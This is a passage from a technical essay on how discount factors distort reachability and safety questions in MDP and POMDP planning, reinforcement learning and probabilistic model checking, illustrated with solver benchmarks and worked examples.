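If every child at depth t + 1 has a gap of at most εγ^(−(t+1)), the parent's gap is at most γ times that, or εγ^(−t). Repeating this up to the root gives a gap of at most ε.

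The initial gap is nowhere larger than some number W, and updates never widen a gap. Once εγ^(−t) reaches W, every belief at that depth passes the test without any work. This happens at

t_max = ⌈log_γ(ε/W)⌉

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, W is at most 20, and for ε = 0.01 no trial goes deeper than 149 steps. Value iteration needed the same number of updates for the same γ and ε in the fully observed case, for the same reason. Smith and Simmons also prove that each trial brings at least one new belief in the search tree within its tolerance. The tree has finitely many beliefs down to depth t_max, so the trials must end.

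The proof is useless for predicting running time. With two actions and two observations, its bound on the number of updates in this example is about 10⁹². In practice, HSVI2 handled a rover problem with more than 100,000 states. On a smaller version, it took about 6 seconds to beat the result that the original HSVI reached after more than 10,000 seconds. Part of that difference came from a faster computer, but Smith and Simmons still put the speedup at over 300 times.

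With γ = 1, the tolerance is ε at every depth and t_max does not exist. The formula for the starting lower bound also divides by zero. Ho and colleagues show that a trial can then loop forever.

Discounting also lets a point-based solver sample distant beliefs more thinly. Smith and Simmons define the discounted reachability of a belief as γᴸ, where L is the smallest number of steps from b₀ to that belief. This measures the belief's relevance and is unrelated to discounting the reward for reaching a target. Their theorem lets the spacing between sampled beliefs widen as γᴸ shrinks, in proportion to 1/(γᴸ)ᵖ for a chosen p between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks more slowly, by a factor of γ^(1−p) per update instead of γ. With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, the factor rises to about 0.975, which roughly doubles the effective horizon. Discounted reachability also ignores probability, so a belief that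 comes up once in a million runs counts as much as a common one at the same distance. Smith and Simmons first tried a measure that took probabilities into account, which described existing solvers better, but the convergence proof did not work for it.

### SARSOP

An agent can usually reach far more beliefs than it would reach by acting optimally. The solver in *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) tries to sample only near this smaller set. The set isn't known until the problem is solved, so the solver estimates it and revises the estimate as its bounds on the optimal value improve.

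SARSOP runs trials much like those of HSVI2, with three changes. First, it can continue a trial past HSVI2's stopping point. It groups beliefs by their initial upper bound and uncertainty, predicts a new belief's value from the average of its group, and continues if the prediction is high enough to raise the lower bound at the root. Second, it can stop a trial early when the bounds elsewhere in the tree already show that the current branch won't matter. Third, it discards an α-vector when other vectors give higher values around all the sampled beliefs, even if the discarded vector would be best at some belief the agent is unlikely to reach.

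The paper describes its observation choice as the same as HSVI2's, but its pseudocode multiplies each observation's probability by the gap without first subtracting the tolerance. In the example above, the products are 0.2 and 0.18, so the search would follow the likely observation.

Kurniawati and colleagues compared SARSOP and HSVI2 on six robot tasks, and SARSOP was clearly better on five. On a 2,653-state underwater navigation task, SARSOP took 72 seconds to reach a reward that HSVI2 took 720 seconds to reach. On Tag, where a robot chases a target that it can see only when both occupy the same cell, SARSOP scored −6.13 in 6 seconds, while HSVI2 had reached −6.40 after two hours. HSVI2 did better on the rover problem, where the robot always knows its own position and HSVI2 can save time by skipping irrelevant vector entries.

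None of these changes removes the dependence on γ. The paper requires γ below 1 "so that the total reward is finite and the problem is well defined". The deeper trials must end once the gap falls to half of εγ^(−t), which at γ = 0.95 allows only about 14 more steps. The theorem that motivates the solver covers the optimally reachable beliefs with balls whose radius is proportional to (1 − γ)², so the balls shrink to points as γ approaches 1.

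### Planning online

HSVI2 and SARSOP compute a policy before the agent acts. An online planner instead searches forward from the current belief, takes one action, updates the belief with the new observation and searches again. It must stop each search somewhere, usually in one of two ways.

A planner can use the discount factor γ to decide when to stop a simulated run. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, stops each run at the depth d where γᵈ falls below a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, that means 90 steps at γ = 0.95 and 459 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, this rule never stops a run. A planner can instead set a fixed step limit, which works for any γ but turns each search into a finite-horizon problem.

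In the five-state example, a step limit affects the planner's estimates more than its behaviour. Suppose the agent can see the state, plans four steps ahead without discounting, and replans after every move. In I, the best four-step plan begins with slow and succeeds with probability 0.576. In B, the best plan begins with return. The agent therefore always plays slow in I and return in B, and reaches the goal with probability 1. The planner finds the best policy but estimates that it fails 42 percent of the time. With a limit of two steps, the agent plays quick and then gamble, and succeeds half the time. A user could not tell from the planner's output which of these situations applied.

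### What the file formats require

The input formats make discounting hard to avoid. *POMDP File Format* specifies the text format used by the solver pomdp-solve and since adopted by other programs. Every file must begin with five lines that give the discount, the states, the actions, the observations, and whether the numbers are rewards or costs. The specification sets no range for the discount, so a modeller may write 1.0, but the format has no line for target states. Someone with a reachability question has to encode the target as a reward and supply a γ that isn't part of the question.

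AdaCompNUS's *SARSOP*, the public code for the solver, reads this format and a related one. R Documentation's *Solve a POMDP Problem using SARSOP* describes an R interface to the same code, which supports only an infinite horizon. The documented range for the discount is 0 to 1 inclusive, but the paper's range excludes 1, so the documented range includes a value for which the algorithm has no guarantee.

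POMDPs.jl, a widely used Julia library, leaves more to the modeller. JuliaPOMDP's *API Documentation* describes a function called discount that returns the problem's discount factor, again with no stated range. The modeller can also mark states as terminal, and no reward arrives after one is reached. These two features are enough to express an indefinite-horizon problem, though a given solver may not be able to handle it. The library's introductory example sets γ to 0.95.

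Verification tools address a different set of basic problems, which *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) lists as reachability probabilities, expected accumulated rewards and steady-state probabilities.

### Competitions, and the planners that kept goals

The first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, used goal-based problems written in PPDDL, a language that describes actions by their preconditions and possible effects. A planner did well if its runs reached the goal. From 2011 the competitions used another language, RDDL, which is better at describing events outside the agent's control, such as cars arriving at a junction. In that year each problem ran for a fixed 40 steps, and the score was the average undiscounted total reward. This format suits tasks such as traffic control, which has no goal state at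 which the work is done. But a 40-step problem can't be used to test whether the agent would ever succeed.

Because planning tools focused on discounted and finite-horizon objectives, Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues (2020) had few options when they wanted to compare planners with model checkers on the probability of reaching a goal. In *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning*, they used the older PPDDL problems because they knew of no RDDL benchmarks with that objective and no RDDL planners that computed it.

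A smaller group of planning researchers kept working on goals without discounting. Most of this work concerns stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal. The standard assumptions are that some policy reaches the goal with certainty and that any policy that doesn't has infinite cost. Planners for these problems use heuristic search, starting from optimistic estimates and exploring only the states reached by the actions that currently look best, so they may never visit most of the states in the model.

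The assumptions fail when the objective is the goal probability, because cycling between states then carries no penalty. In the five-state example, a search that starts with an estimate of 1 everywhere can settle on moving between I and B forever and never lower that estimate. FRET (2011) runs the heuristic search, finds and removes such traps in the result, and runs the search again. I-Dual (2017) avoids the repeated runs by using linear programming.

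Klauck and colleagues wrote translators in both directions between PPDDL and JANI, a common input language for model checkers. They then ran three model checkers (PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset) and two planners on problems from both fields. Overall, each field's tools did best on their own benchmarks, although on some problem families a tool from the other field did as well as any. Model-checking benchmarks often consist of many nearly identical components, which model checkers can store compactly. They also use numeric variables, which become cumbersome in PPDDL. Planning benchmarks have less of this repetition, and reordering the variables in the input file can slow a model checker dramatically. The results therefore reflect how each field writes its problems as much as whose algorithms are better. They also show that heuristic search is useful in a model checker, and Klauck and colleagues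 later added a version of it, with FRET, to the Modest Toolset.

### Control tasks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots usually uses γ = 0.99 and caps the length of each episode (one run from start to finish). Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of learning algorithms, uses 0.99 by default. Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments, stops its pole-balancing task after 500 steps and most of its simulated walking robots after 1,000.

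Balancing a pole earns a reward of 1 per step, so at γ = 0.99 an endless run is worth 100 and a 500-step run is worth 99.3. With a 500-step cap, the learner therefore has almost nothing to gain from the steps that are cut off. Researchers nevertheless usually report the undiscounted total, which is 500 for a full run. They train the agent on one objective and evaluate it on another, and the practice persists because on such tasks a policy that does well on the discounted objective mostly does well on the undiscounted one.

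With a time limit, an episode can also end while the pole is still up. The future value is then about 100, whereas it is zero if the pole falls. A learner that treats the two endings alike will get contradictory evidence about the value of the same state. Gymnasium therefore reports them separately, so that the algorithm can add the estimated future value only when time runs out.

### Language models

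Reinforcement learning for language models follows a different convention, one closer to verification. The agent's state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word), and a special action ends the response. In the common setup for mathematics and code, a checker then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training caps the response at H tokens and uses γ = 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the expected return is then exactly the probability of a correct answer within H tokens. This is a reachability probability with a step limit. The paper's baseline, GRPO, compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. It scores each response as a whole and needs no discount.

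With γ = 1 a correct answer after 4,000 tokens earns as much as one after 400, and long responses cost money and time. Ayoub and colleagues therefore put the discount back in. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful responses have average length L, its discounted value is approximately

p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

When γ is close to 1, the success probability matters most and response length only breaks ties. They prove that, within any finite set of policies, a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 (Blackwell's criterion) has the highest success probability and, among policies with that probability, the shortest successful responses.

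The weak spot is deciding how close γ must be to 1. The proof bounds the error of the approximation by (H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)²/2. With H capped at 2,048 tokens, keeping that error below 0.01 takes a γ above 0.9999. The bound is a worst case, and in practice Ayoub and colleagues lower γ until training accuracy starts to fall.

They tested this on open models from 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B kept its accuracy of 91 percent while its responses shrank from 218 tokens to 170. On the harder MATH collection, its accuracy went from 64.8 to 64.6 percent and its response length from 491 tokens to 385. On four sets of harder problems, Phi-4 used 33 to 43 percent fewer tokens. Its accuracy rose on three of the four, in one case from 51 to 61 percent, and fell slightly on the fourth. The accuracy gains deserve little weight because the test sets are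 small (the 2025 AIME exams have 30 problems in all), but the savings in length look solid. The stable accuracy is less surprising given that the researchers kept only settings of γ that matched the baseline's accuracy in training. In a sweep on another model without this selection, a lower γ reliably gave shorter answers, but some of them were wrong.

Discounting can lead a learner to cut parts of its output that it needs. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by half a point to a point. The model had begun to leave out formatting marks that the checker needs, and it sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers. They also had to limit how much the model could change between updates, because otherwise it could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

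### The case for these choices

Bounded totals are the least controversial benefit, since a neural network that has to predict values can then work with a known range.

Discounting also makes learning from samples less noisy. Suppose each step's reward varies independently with variance σ². The undiscounted total over 1,000 steps has variance 1,000σ², while the discounted total at γ = 0.99 has variance of at most σ²/(1 − γ²), about 50σ². The typical error in a single sample is therefore more than four times smaller. However, the sample now estimates the discounted total instead of the undiscounted one, and whether the lower noise justifies this change depends on how much of the reward comes late.

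A lower γ can also improve approximate planning when the planner knows the model exactly. *Improving Offline Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs by Reducing Discount Factors* (2018) reports that some fast POMDP planners did significantly better on the original problem when they planned with a lower γ than the problem specified. These planners assume that the agent will soon know more than it really will. A lower γ plausibly helps because it gives less weight to the part of the future where that mistake does the most damage. In Tetris, the natural γ is 1 because a cleared line counts the same whenever it happens, yet approximate value iteration still played better with a lower γ.

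The remaining argument is that people often want things sooner. In one of the SARSOP tasks, a home-care robot earns its reward only if it arrives before a call button goes off, and a language model's user pays for every token. In such cases the objective should include a preference for speed, but a small penalty per step has nearly the same effect as a discount and is easier to explain.

The rover problem on which HSVI and SARSOP both ran shows how much a discount can affect the best policy without anyone remarking on it. A rover earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the map. Moving and scanning carry no penalty, so discounting is the only reason to hurry. Without it, the best rover would scan each rock until it was sure and collect every good one, for a total of 50 if four of the eight rocks are good. The solvers' best discounted score is about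 21. At γ = 0.95, a good rock 20 steps away is worth only 3.6, so a rover may do best to leave some good rocks behind.

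## What discounting does to a question about reachability

Suppose we want the highest probability with which a robot can ever reach its charger, but our solver requires γ below 1. The usual workaround is to give a reward of 1 on arrival, set γ to something like 0.99, and treat the result as a probability. But the solver computes E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps until arrival, which differs from the probability of arriving, P(N < ∞). The policy that maximises E[γᴺ] may also not be the one most likely to arrive. Either error can occur without the other, and the wrong number is much easier to correct than the wrong policy.

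### The number is too low

A run that reaches the target at step N contributes γᴺ, which is at most 1, so E[γᴺ] can't exceed P(N < ∞) under any policy, and it is lower whenever reaching the target takes time. Ho and colleagues note that if the best policy needs n steps to succeed with probability p, the discounted value can be as low as γⁿp. At γ = 0.95, a robot that is certain to arrive after 100 steps has a discounted value of about 0.006.

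The gap also has an upper limit. Since 1 − γᴺ is never more than N(1 − γ),

P(N < ∞) − E[γᴺ] ≤ (1 − γ) · L

where L is the policy's average number of steps to the target, with every run that never arrives counting as 0. The best policy in the five-state example takes 14 steps on average, so at γ = 0.999 its discounted value is at most 0.014 too low.

When the target is something good, underestimating the probability of reaching it errs on the side of caution. If a design needs a success probability of at least 0.9, a discounted value of 0.92 shows that it meets the requirement, but a value of 0.6 doesn't settle the question and may lead someone to reject a good design.

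When the target is a failure, the same inequality understates the risk. Take two designs for a chemical tank that processes a batch in 200 steps. The liner of design A wears out slowly, and at step 200 the tank bursts with probability 0.3. Design B has a valve that jams at step 5 with probability 0.02, and nothing else can go wrong. The discounted failure values are as follows:

| γ | Design A | Design B |
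|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00001 | 0.015 |
| 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 0.999 | 0.246 | 0.020 |
| none (true probability) | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Design A bursts in 30 percent of runs, but at γ = 0.99 it passes a safety requirement of at most 5 percent risk. For any γ below about 0.986, it even looks safer than design B, because 0.3γ²⁰⁰ is then smaller than 0.02γ⁵.

The user can sometimes get an upper bound on the risk by discounting the good outcome instead. Design A finishes its batch safely with probability 0.7. At γ = 0.999 this has a discounted value of 0.573, so the risk is at most 0.427, while discounting failure gives a lower bound of 0.246. At γ = 0.95 the bounds are still correct, but at 0.00001 and 0.99998 they are too far apart to be useful. This method also requires every run to end. A machine that is supposed to run forever never reaches a "finished safely" state. If it has a 1 percent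 chance of failing at every step, it is certain to fail eventually, yet its discounted failure value at γ = 0.95 is only 0.16.

### The five-state example with discounting

In the five-state example, the agent can play quick or slow in state I, and return or gamble in state B. Without discounting, the best policy is to play slow in I and return in B, which reaches the goal with probability 1. Adding a discount factor γ changes which policy is best.

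Let g be the discount that the agent expects to accumulate while it plays slow in I and waits to reach T. Each attempt costs one step and works with probability 0.1, so g = γ(0.1 + 0.9g), and therefore

g = 0.1γ / (1 − 0.9γ)

The three policies that can reach the goal then have these discounted values from I:

- quick and gamble: 0.5γ², because the goal is two steps away and the gamble works half the time
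- slow and gamble: g · γ(0.8 + 0.1γ), where 0.8 is the direct route from T and 0.1γ is the detour through B followed by a lucky gamble
- slow and return: v = g(0.8γ + 0.2γ²v), which gives v = 0.8γg / (1 − 0.2γ²g)

To find where slow overtakes quick, set the first two values equal:

0.5γ² = 0.1γ² (0.8 + 0.1γ) / (1 − 0.9γ)

Cancelling γ² and multiplying out gives 0.5 − 0.45γ = 0.08 + 0.01γ, so 0.42 = 0.46γ and γ = 21/23, or about 0.913. The agent takes the bottom route when γ is below this value.

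The choice in B changes at a higher γ. Gambling there is worth 0.5γ, and returning is worth γ times the value of I, so returning is better when the value of I exceeds 0.5. At the point of indifference, the slow-and-gamble formula gives the value of I. Setting it to 0.5 gives γ³ + 8γ² + 45γ = 50, so γ ≈ 0.937.

| γ | quick, gamble | slow, gamble | slow, return | True success probability of the best discounted policy |
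|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.5 |
| 0.93 | 0.432 | 0.474 | 0.471 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.451 | 0.557 | 0.565 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.808 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.890 | 0.986 | 1 |

At γ = 0.95, an exact solver finds the right policy, which always succeeds, but returns a value of 0.565 for it. At γ = 0.9, the solver chooses a policy that succeeds only half the time, with a value of 0.405, even though a policy that always succeeds is available.

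In the row for γ = 0.95, slow-and-return beats slow-and-gamble by only 0.008, so a solver with an error tolerance of 0.01 may legitimately return either one. If it returns slow-and-gamble, the user gets a policy that fails one time in ten, even though γ is on the right side of both thresholds. Discounting shrinks the differences between policies as well as their values, so the solver's tolerance has to be stricter than the user's.

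*DeepLTL* (2024) gives a similar example, adapted from earlier work by Voloshin and colleagues, for a task in which the agent has to keep returning to an accepting state forever. One action always leads into a loop that contains an accepting state. The other leads into such a loop with probability 0.99 and into a dead end with probability 0.01. Maximising the ordinary discounted return selects the risky action.

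These examples depend on randomness. If every action has a single certain outcome, maximising γᴺ means finding the shortest path to the target, and the agent reaches it whatever γ is. Discounting leads to the wrong policy only when a more reliable route takes longer.

### Checking the policy afterwards

A model checker can easily correct the wrong number by computing the undiscounted success probability of the policy that the solver returned. In the five-state example, this changes 0.565 to 1 at γ = 0.95 and 0.405 to 0.5 at γ = 0.9. The 0.5 is correct for the returned policy, but a better policy exists, and nothing in the output indicates this.

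Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, built a tool that combines a discounted planner with an undiscounted safety check. An online planner called DESPOT picks actions at γ = 0.95, with a reward of −1 for entering a bad state. A learning algorithm turns these choices into a small controller, and the model checker Storm computes the undiscounted probability that the controller stays safe. If that probability is too low, Storm returns a set of failing runs, which the learning algorithm uses to find where the controller departs from the planner. Any controller that passes the check meets the safety threshold, whatever γ the planner used.

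The planner can still propose bad actions. In one test, a robot had to avoid holes in a grid without being able to tell the safe cells apart, and the required probability of staying safe was 0.5. The tool succeeded on 5 of 5 random grids of size 5 × 5, but on 2 of 5 at 10 × 10, 1 of 5 at 15 × 15 and none at 20 × 20. PAYNT, which searches directly among small controllers and uses no discount, solved 19 of the same 20 grids. The planner's discount is one plausible cause, since a fall 60 steps ahead is weighted by only 0.046 at γ = 0.95. But DESPOT also relies on sampling and a limited search, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify the error from the fixed γ for each example, and that longer tasks may be more sensitive to it.

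A low γ can be harmless when there is no fast but risky alternative to the reliable route. For example, on a corridor task that requires 50 moves right and then one down, the same tool found a controller that met a threshold of 0.99.

### Is there a γ that is close enough to 1?

In a finite MDP, a policy that maximizes the discounted value also maximizes the reachability probability once γ is close enough to 1. This follows from the argument behind Blackwell's criterion, which requires a policy to be optimal for every γ close enough to 1. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, like the three formulas above. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ, so above some γ < 1 the ranking of the policies no longer changes. Each policy's discounted value tends to its reachability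 probability as γ tends to 1, so the policy ranked first above that γ also has the highest reachability probability.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how, in general, the possible values of γ split into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The five-state example has three segments. The last one begins at the Blackwell discount factor, also called the Blackwell threshold, which is about 0.937 here. Above this threshold, every discounted optimum is Blackwell optimal.

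Finiteness matters because a robust MDP, where the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities, may have no last crossing. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) constructs a robust MDP with two actions whose values cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for every γ near 1.

### Why nobody knows that γ beforehand

The threshold depends on the numbers in the model, and it can move a long way when one of them changes a little. Replace the 0.1 chance of leaving I in the five-state example by a general probability p. The same algebra as before puts the point where slow overtakes quick at

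γ = (5 − 8p) / (5 − 4p)

For p = 0.1 this threshold is 21/23 again. For p = 0.01 it is 0.992, so an agent with the common default of γ = 0.99 takes the quick route and succeeds half the time, although slow-and-return still succeeds with probability 1. For p = 0.001 it is 0.9992. Each time p falls by a factor of ten, γ must be about ten times closer to 1.

The number of states can affect how close γ must be to 1 more than a small probability does. For example, an agent might win by flipping 20 heads in a row, with each tail sending it back to the start. At the start, it can instead take a single gamble that wins with probability 1/2. If it keeps flipping, it wins with probability 1, after about 2.1 million flips on average. A discounted agent prefers the gamble unless 1 − γ is below about 1/2²¹, which is an effective horizon of more than 2 million steps. The model has 22 states and no probability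 below 1/2, and each additional head required roughly doubles the horizon at which the agent prefers to keep flipping.

Some formulas give a sufficient γ from a few easily read features of the model. *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) gives formulas that need only three: the number of states, the largest reward (as a whole number), and a common denominator for the transition probabilities. The results cover games in which two players take turns, and an MDP is the special case with one player.

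For the five-state example, with a sixth state added so that the goal gives its reward only once, the three features are 6, 1 and 10. The formula then guarantees that the threshold is at most about 1 − 10⁻¹⁷, while the true threshold is 0.937. The largest double-precision number below 1 is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, so a program would round the guaranteed value to 1, which makes the problem undiscounted again.

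This was a large improvement on earlier formulas, including one that Grand-Clément and Petrik had published in 2023. Gaubert and colleagues still described their bounds as "very close to 1", and they left open whether this was a weakness of the proof or a fact about MDPs. In the worst case, the threshold really is very close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds again and reviews and improves the known bad examples. In earlier examples with random transitions, the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3) for n states. With general rewards, it can grow faster than any polynomial even when no action is random. Since the running time of the standard discounted algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ), a sufficient γ may exist but be of no practical use.

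An agent that learns by trial and error is worse off because it doesn't have the model. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a γ that is provably good enough for tasks written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for properties of whole runs. The effective horizon it requires depends on how long a run takes to settle into its final behaviour and how long it then goes between rewards. To bound these quantities in a general MDP, the method assumes that the user knows the number of states and the smallest non-zero transition probability. That probability is hard to know, because a learner can take a long time to see a very rare transition even once.

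For POMDPs, no algorithm can always find a γ close enough to 1 to bring the best discounted value within a given error of the best reachability probability. Such a γ always exists, because the best discounted value tends to the best reachability probability as γ tends to 1. For any fixed γ below 1, a program can compute the discounted value as accurately as the user likes, because rewards far enough in the future hardly count. A general method for choosing γ would therefore make it possible to approximate reachability probabilities in every POMDP, which no algorithm can do.

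Asking for less helps somewhat. The Blackwell threshold guarantees the exact best policy, and two policies that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.9000001 may need an enormous effective horizon to tell them apart, which few users would care about. Suppose the policy with the highest success probability P\* has the average step count L defined earlier. The discounted optimum has a discounted value at least as high as that policy's, and its true success probability is higher still, so

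true success probability of the discounted optimum ≥ P\* − (1 − γ) · L

With L = 14 and γ = 0.999, the loss is at most 0.014. Gaubert and colleagues mention a similar result for the long-run average, in which an error of ε requires γ to be at least 1 − ε/H, where H measures how long the agent needs to get from one state to another. These rules are the most practical ones available, but they require knowing L or H. An engineer who knows that any sensible route takes a few hundred steps can choose γ with some confidence, but in the coin-flipping game L is over 2 million.

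### SARSOP at several discount factors

In 2024, Ho and colleagues tested the effect of moving γ towards 1. They ran SARSOP, which narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the discounted value, on benchmarks where the goal is to compute a reachability probability. Each run had a 900-second limit. Grid-av 20 is a 20 × 20 grid with five obstacles, in which the robot can't see its position and each attempted move fails with probability 0.5. In Refuel6, a vehicle crosses a 6 × 6 grid with a limited energy supply and has to recharge on the way. The last row gives the results from their own undiscounted solver.

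| γ | Grid-av 20 | Refuel6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.155 to 0.212 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.332 to 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.709 to 0.721 | 0.63 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 to 0.782 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 to 1 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| no discount | 0.782 to 0.783 | 0.672 |

At γ = 0.95, a common choice, the interval for Grid-av 20 was 0.028 to 0.049, so its upper end was about a sixteenth of the true probability of reaching the target. SARSOP's bounds correctly enclose the discounted value, but only the lower one is also a sound bound on that probability. The inequality for the gap, applied at γ = 0.999, shows that successful runs of the best policy take at least 78 steps on average. At γ = 0.95, a success at step 78 is weighted by 0.95⁷⁸, or about 0.02.

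As γ rises, the discounting error shrinks and the search gets harder. On Grid-av 20, values of γ around 0.99999 give an accurate answer that the solver can still compute. None of the values tested on Refuel6 does. At 0.999 the solver took 200 seconds to converge to 0.63, which is still 0.04 too low, and at 0.99999 it ran out of time with an interval that rules out very little. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the many loops in Refuel6, which lead to deep trials that make little progress. On the small 4 × 4 version of the grid problem, SARSOP found the correct 0.928 in under a second even at 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. A user can't easily tell in advance whether their problem will behave like Refuel6 or like the grid problems.

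Ho and colleagues report only values, not the undiscounted success probabilities of the policies that SARSOP returned. Their experiment therefore shows that the values are wrong, but not whether the policies are too. The policy with a value of 0.39 on Refuel6 may well succeed two times in three.

Part of the result will become outdated, because a faster solver would move the point at which the search fails. A later paper, *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025), shows that there is room for such a speedup. It measured SARSOP's running time against γ on small problems and found that starting from tighter upper bounds saves more time as γ rises. However, the savings appeared on problems without a goal state, and the tighter bounds made almost no difference on a goal-oriented rock-sampling task. The paper also measured speed on discounted problems, so it doesn't retest the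 accuracy figures. Better software won't raise the low values at γ = 0.95 and 0.99, because they follow from the model and γ.

### When speed is part of the goal

One defense of discounting is that speed matters in real missions. A reachability probability gives a rescue next year the same value as a rescue today. If the chance of leaving I in the five-state example is 0.001, the policy that always succeeds needs about 1,250 steps on average, and a user might reasonably prefer the two-step gamble.

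The reply is right about missions, but it doesn't by itself justify a particular γ. The discount factor determines how much success probability is worth giving up to finish sooner. At γ = 0.95, saving 14 steps is worth giving up about half of the success probability, since 0.95¹⁴ is 0.49. At γ = 0.99, it is worth giving up 13 percent. Someone who would refuse that trade shouldn't use that γ, and someone who copied 0.95 from a solver's example file hasn't considered the trade.

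Discounting is most clearly justified when there is a real hazard, because E[γᴺ] is the probability of reaching the target before a breakdown that has probability 1 − γ at every step. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that this interpretation also holds when the agent must avoid a forbidden region on the way. If a drone has a 0.1 percent chance per step of permanently losing its radio link, regardless of its actions, then γ = 0.999 is a measured property of the system.

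Few hazards are constant. Batteries fail more often in the cold, and a drone in a storm is more likely to lose its link than one on the ground. The modeller can represent such hazards by adding a breakdown state and letting the probability of entering it depend on the current state and action. The undiscounted question can then be asked about the enlarged model. When the hazard is constant, this gives the same answer as discounting.

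Discounting makes little difference between meeting a deadline and just missing it. If the robot has to arrive within 100 steps, arriving at step 101 is worthless, but with γ = 0.99 an arrival at step 100 counts as 0.366 and one at step 101 as 0.362. The probability of arriving within 100 steps expresses the deadline exactly. If each step also uses fuel, a tool can report the success probability and the average time side by side, so that a person can weigh them.

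Users can also write the preference for speed into the specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies a version of LTL with discount factors, in which a run that reaches its goal sooner gets a higher value. The formula then makes the tradeoff between speed and other goals explicit. Under a single discount factor, the memory that an optimal policy needs can grow as the factor rises, and with several different factors an optimal policy may need infinite memory. The logic also gives a higher value to a run that fails later, if failure can't be avoided. That preference is sensible for a pump that the operator will replace next year anyway, but for a nuclear waste store it means preferring that a leak harm later generations.

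## Why verification tools ask undiscounted questions

Verification starts from a requirement, for example that the probability of a crash must stay below one in a million. A probabilistic model checker has to decide whether a model meets that requirement as written, so it can't give a late crash less weight than an early one unless the requirement does.

### Who makes the choices

In planning, the agent picks the actions of an MDP, but in verification the actions often stand for decisions that the designer can't control or hasn't made yet, such as the order in which a network's processors take turns. A safe design has to be safe whatever these choices are. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, accordingly define verification so that a bound on a probability holds only if it holds under every policy.

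In the tools' notation, `P<=0.01 [F "crash"]` requires the probability of ever reaching a crash state to be at most 0.01, where F means "eventually". Storm checks an upper bound like this against the maximum probability over all policies, and a lower bound against the minimum. To compute the probability itself, a user has to write `Pmax=?` or `Pmin=?`, because `P=?` has no single answer when the probability depends on the policy.

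The same tools can also look for a single policy that meets a requirement, a task that Kwiatkowska and colleagues call strategy synthesis. In the five-state example, synthesis succeeds for the requirement to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9, because playing slow in I and return in B reaches the goal with probability 1. Verification of the same requirement fails because an agent that plays quick in I and return in B moves between the two states forever.

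The worst policy is sometimes unrealistically bad. A scheduler that never lets one processor act can block almost any protocol, so verifiers often consider only "fair" policies, which exclude such schedulers. Baier and colleagues give the example of a state with one action that stays there and another that moves to the target. The lowest probability of reaching the target is 0 over all policies but 1 over the fair ones. Considering only fair policies doesn't change the highest probability of reaching a target, as long as some fair policy exists, so an upper bound on the risk of failure needs no fairness assumption.

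### One in a million

Discounting understates the risk of late failures, as the chemical tank example showed, so the probability of failure can be above 10⁻⁶ even when the discounted value is below it. At γ = 0.99, a machine that is certain to fail at step 1,375 has a discounted value just under 10⁻⁶.

Adding a time limit that isn't in the requirement causes the same trouble. This machine's probability of failing within 1,000 steps is 0, which is correct for a 1,000-step mission but dangerous to rely on if the machine stays in service.

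Some requirements need a time limit. A machine that has a constant failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per step and runs until it breaks will eventually fail with probability 1. It therefore cannot meet any limit below 1 on the probability of ever failing, so its requirement has to limit the probability of failure within a set period. Over 1,000 steps, that probability is about 10⁻⁷.

Many protocols have no natural period. Baier and colleagues mention the consensus problem, in which processors must agree on a bit even though one may crash. No deterministic algorithm solves it if the processors exchange messages without a shared clock. Coin flips make agreement possible with probability 1, but nobody can say in advance how many flips it will take.

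Another difficulty is that a step in a verification model often doesn't correspond to a unit of time. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With the best play, they win with probability 0.6314, and a game lasts 21 to 22 rounds on average. The model uses two transitions per round, one for throwing the die and one for acting on the result. At γ = 0.95, a win after 21 rounds would count as 0.12 in this model but as 0.34 in a model with one transition per round, although the winning probability is the same in both.

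### Expected cost until the task is done

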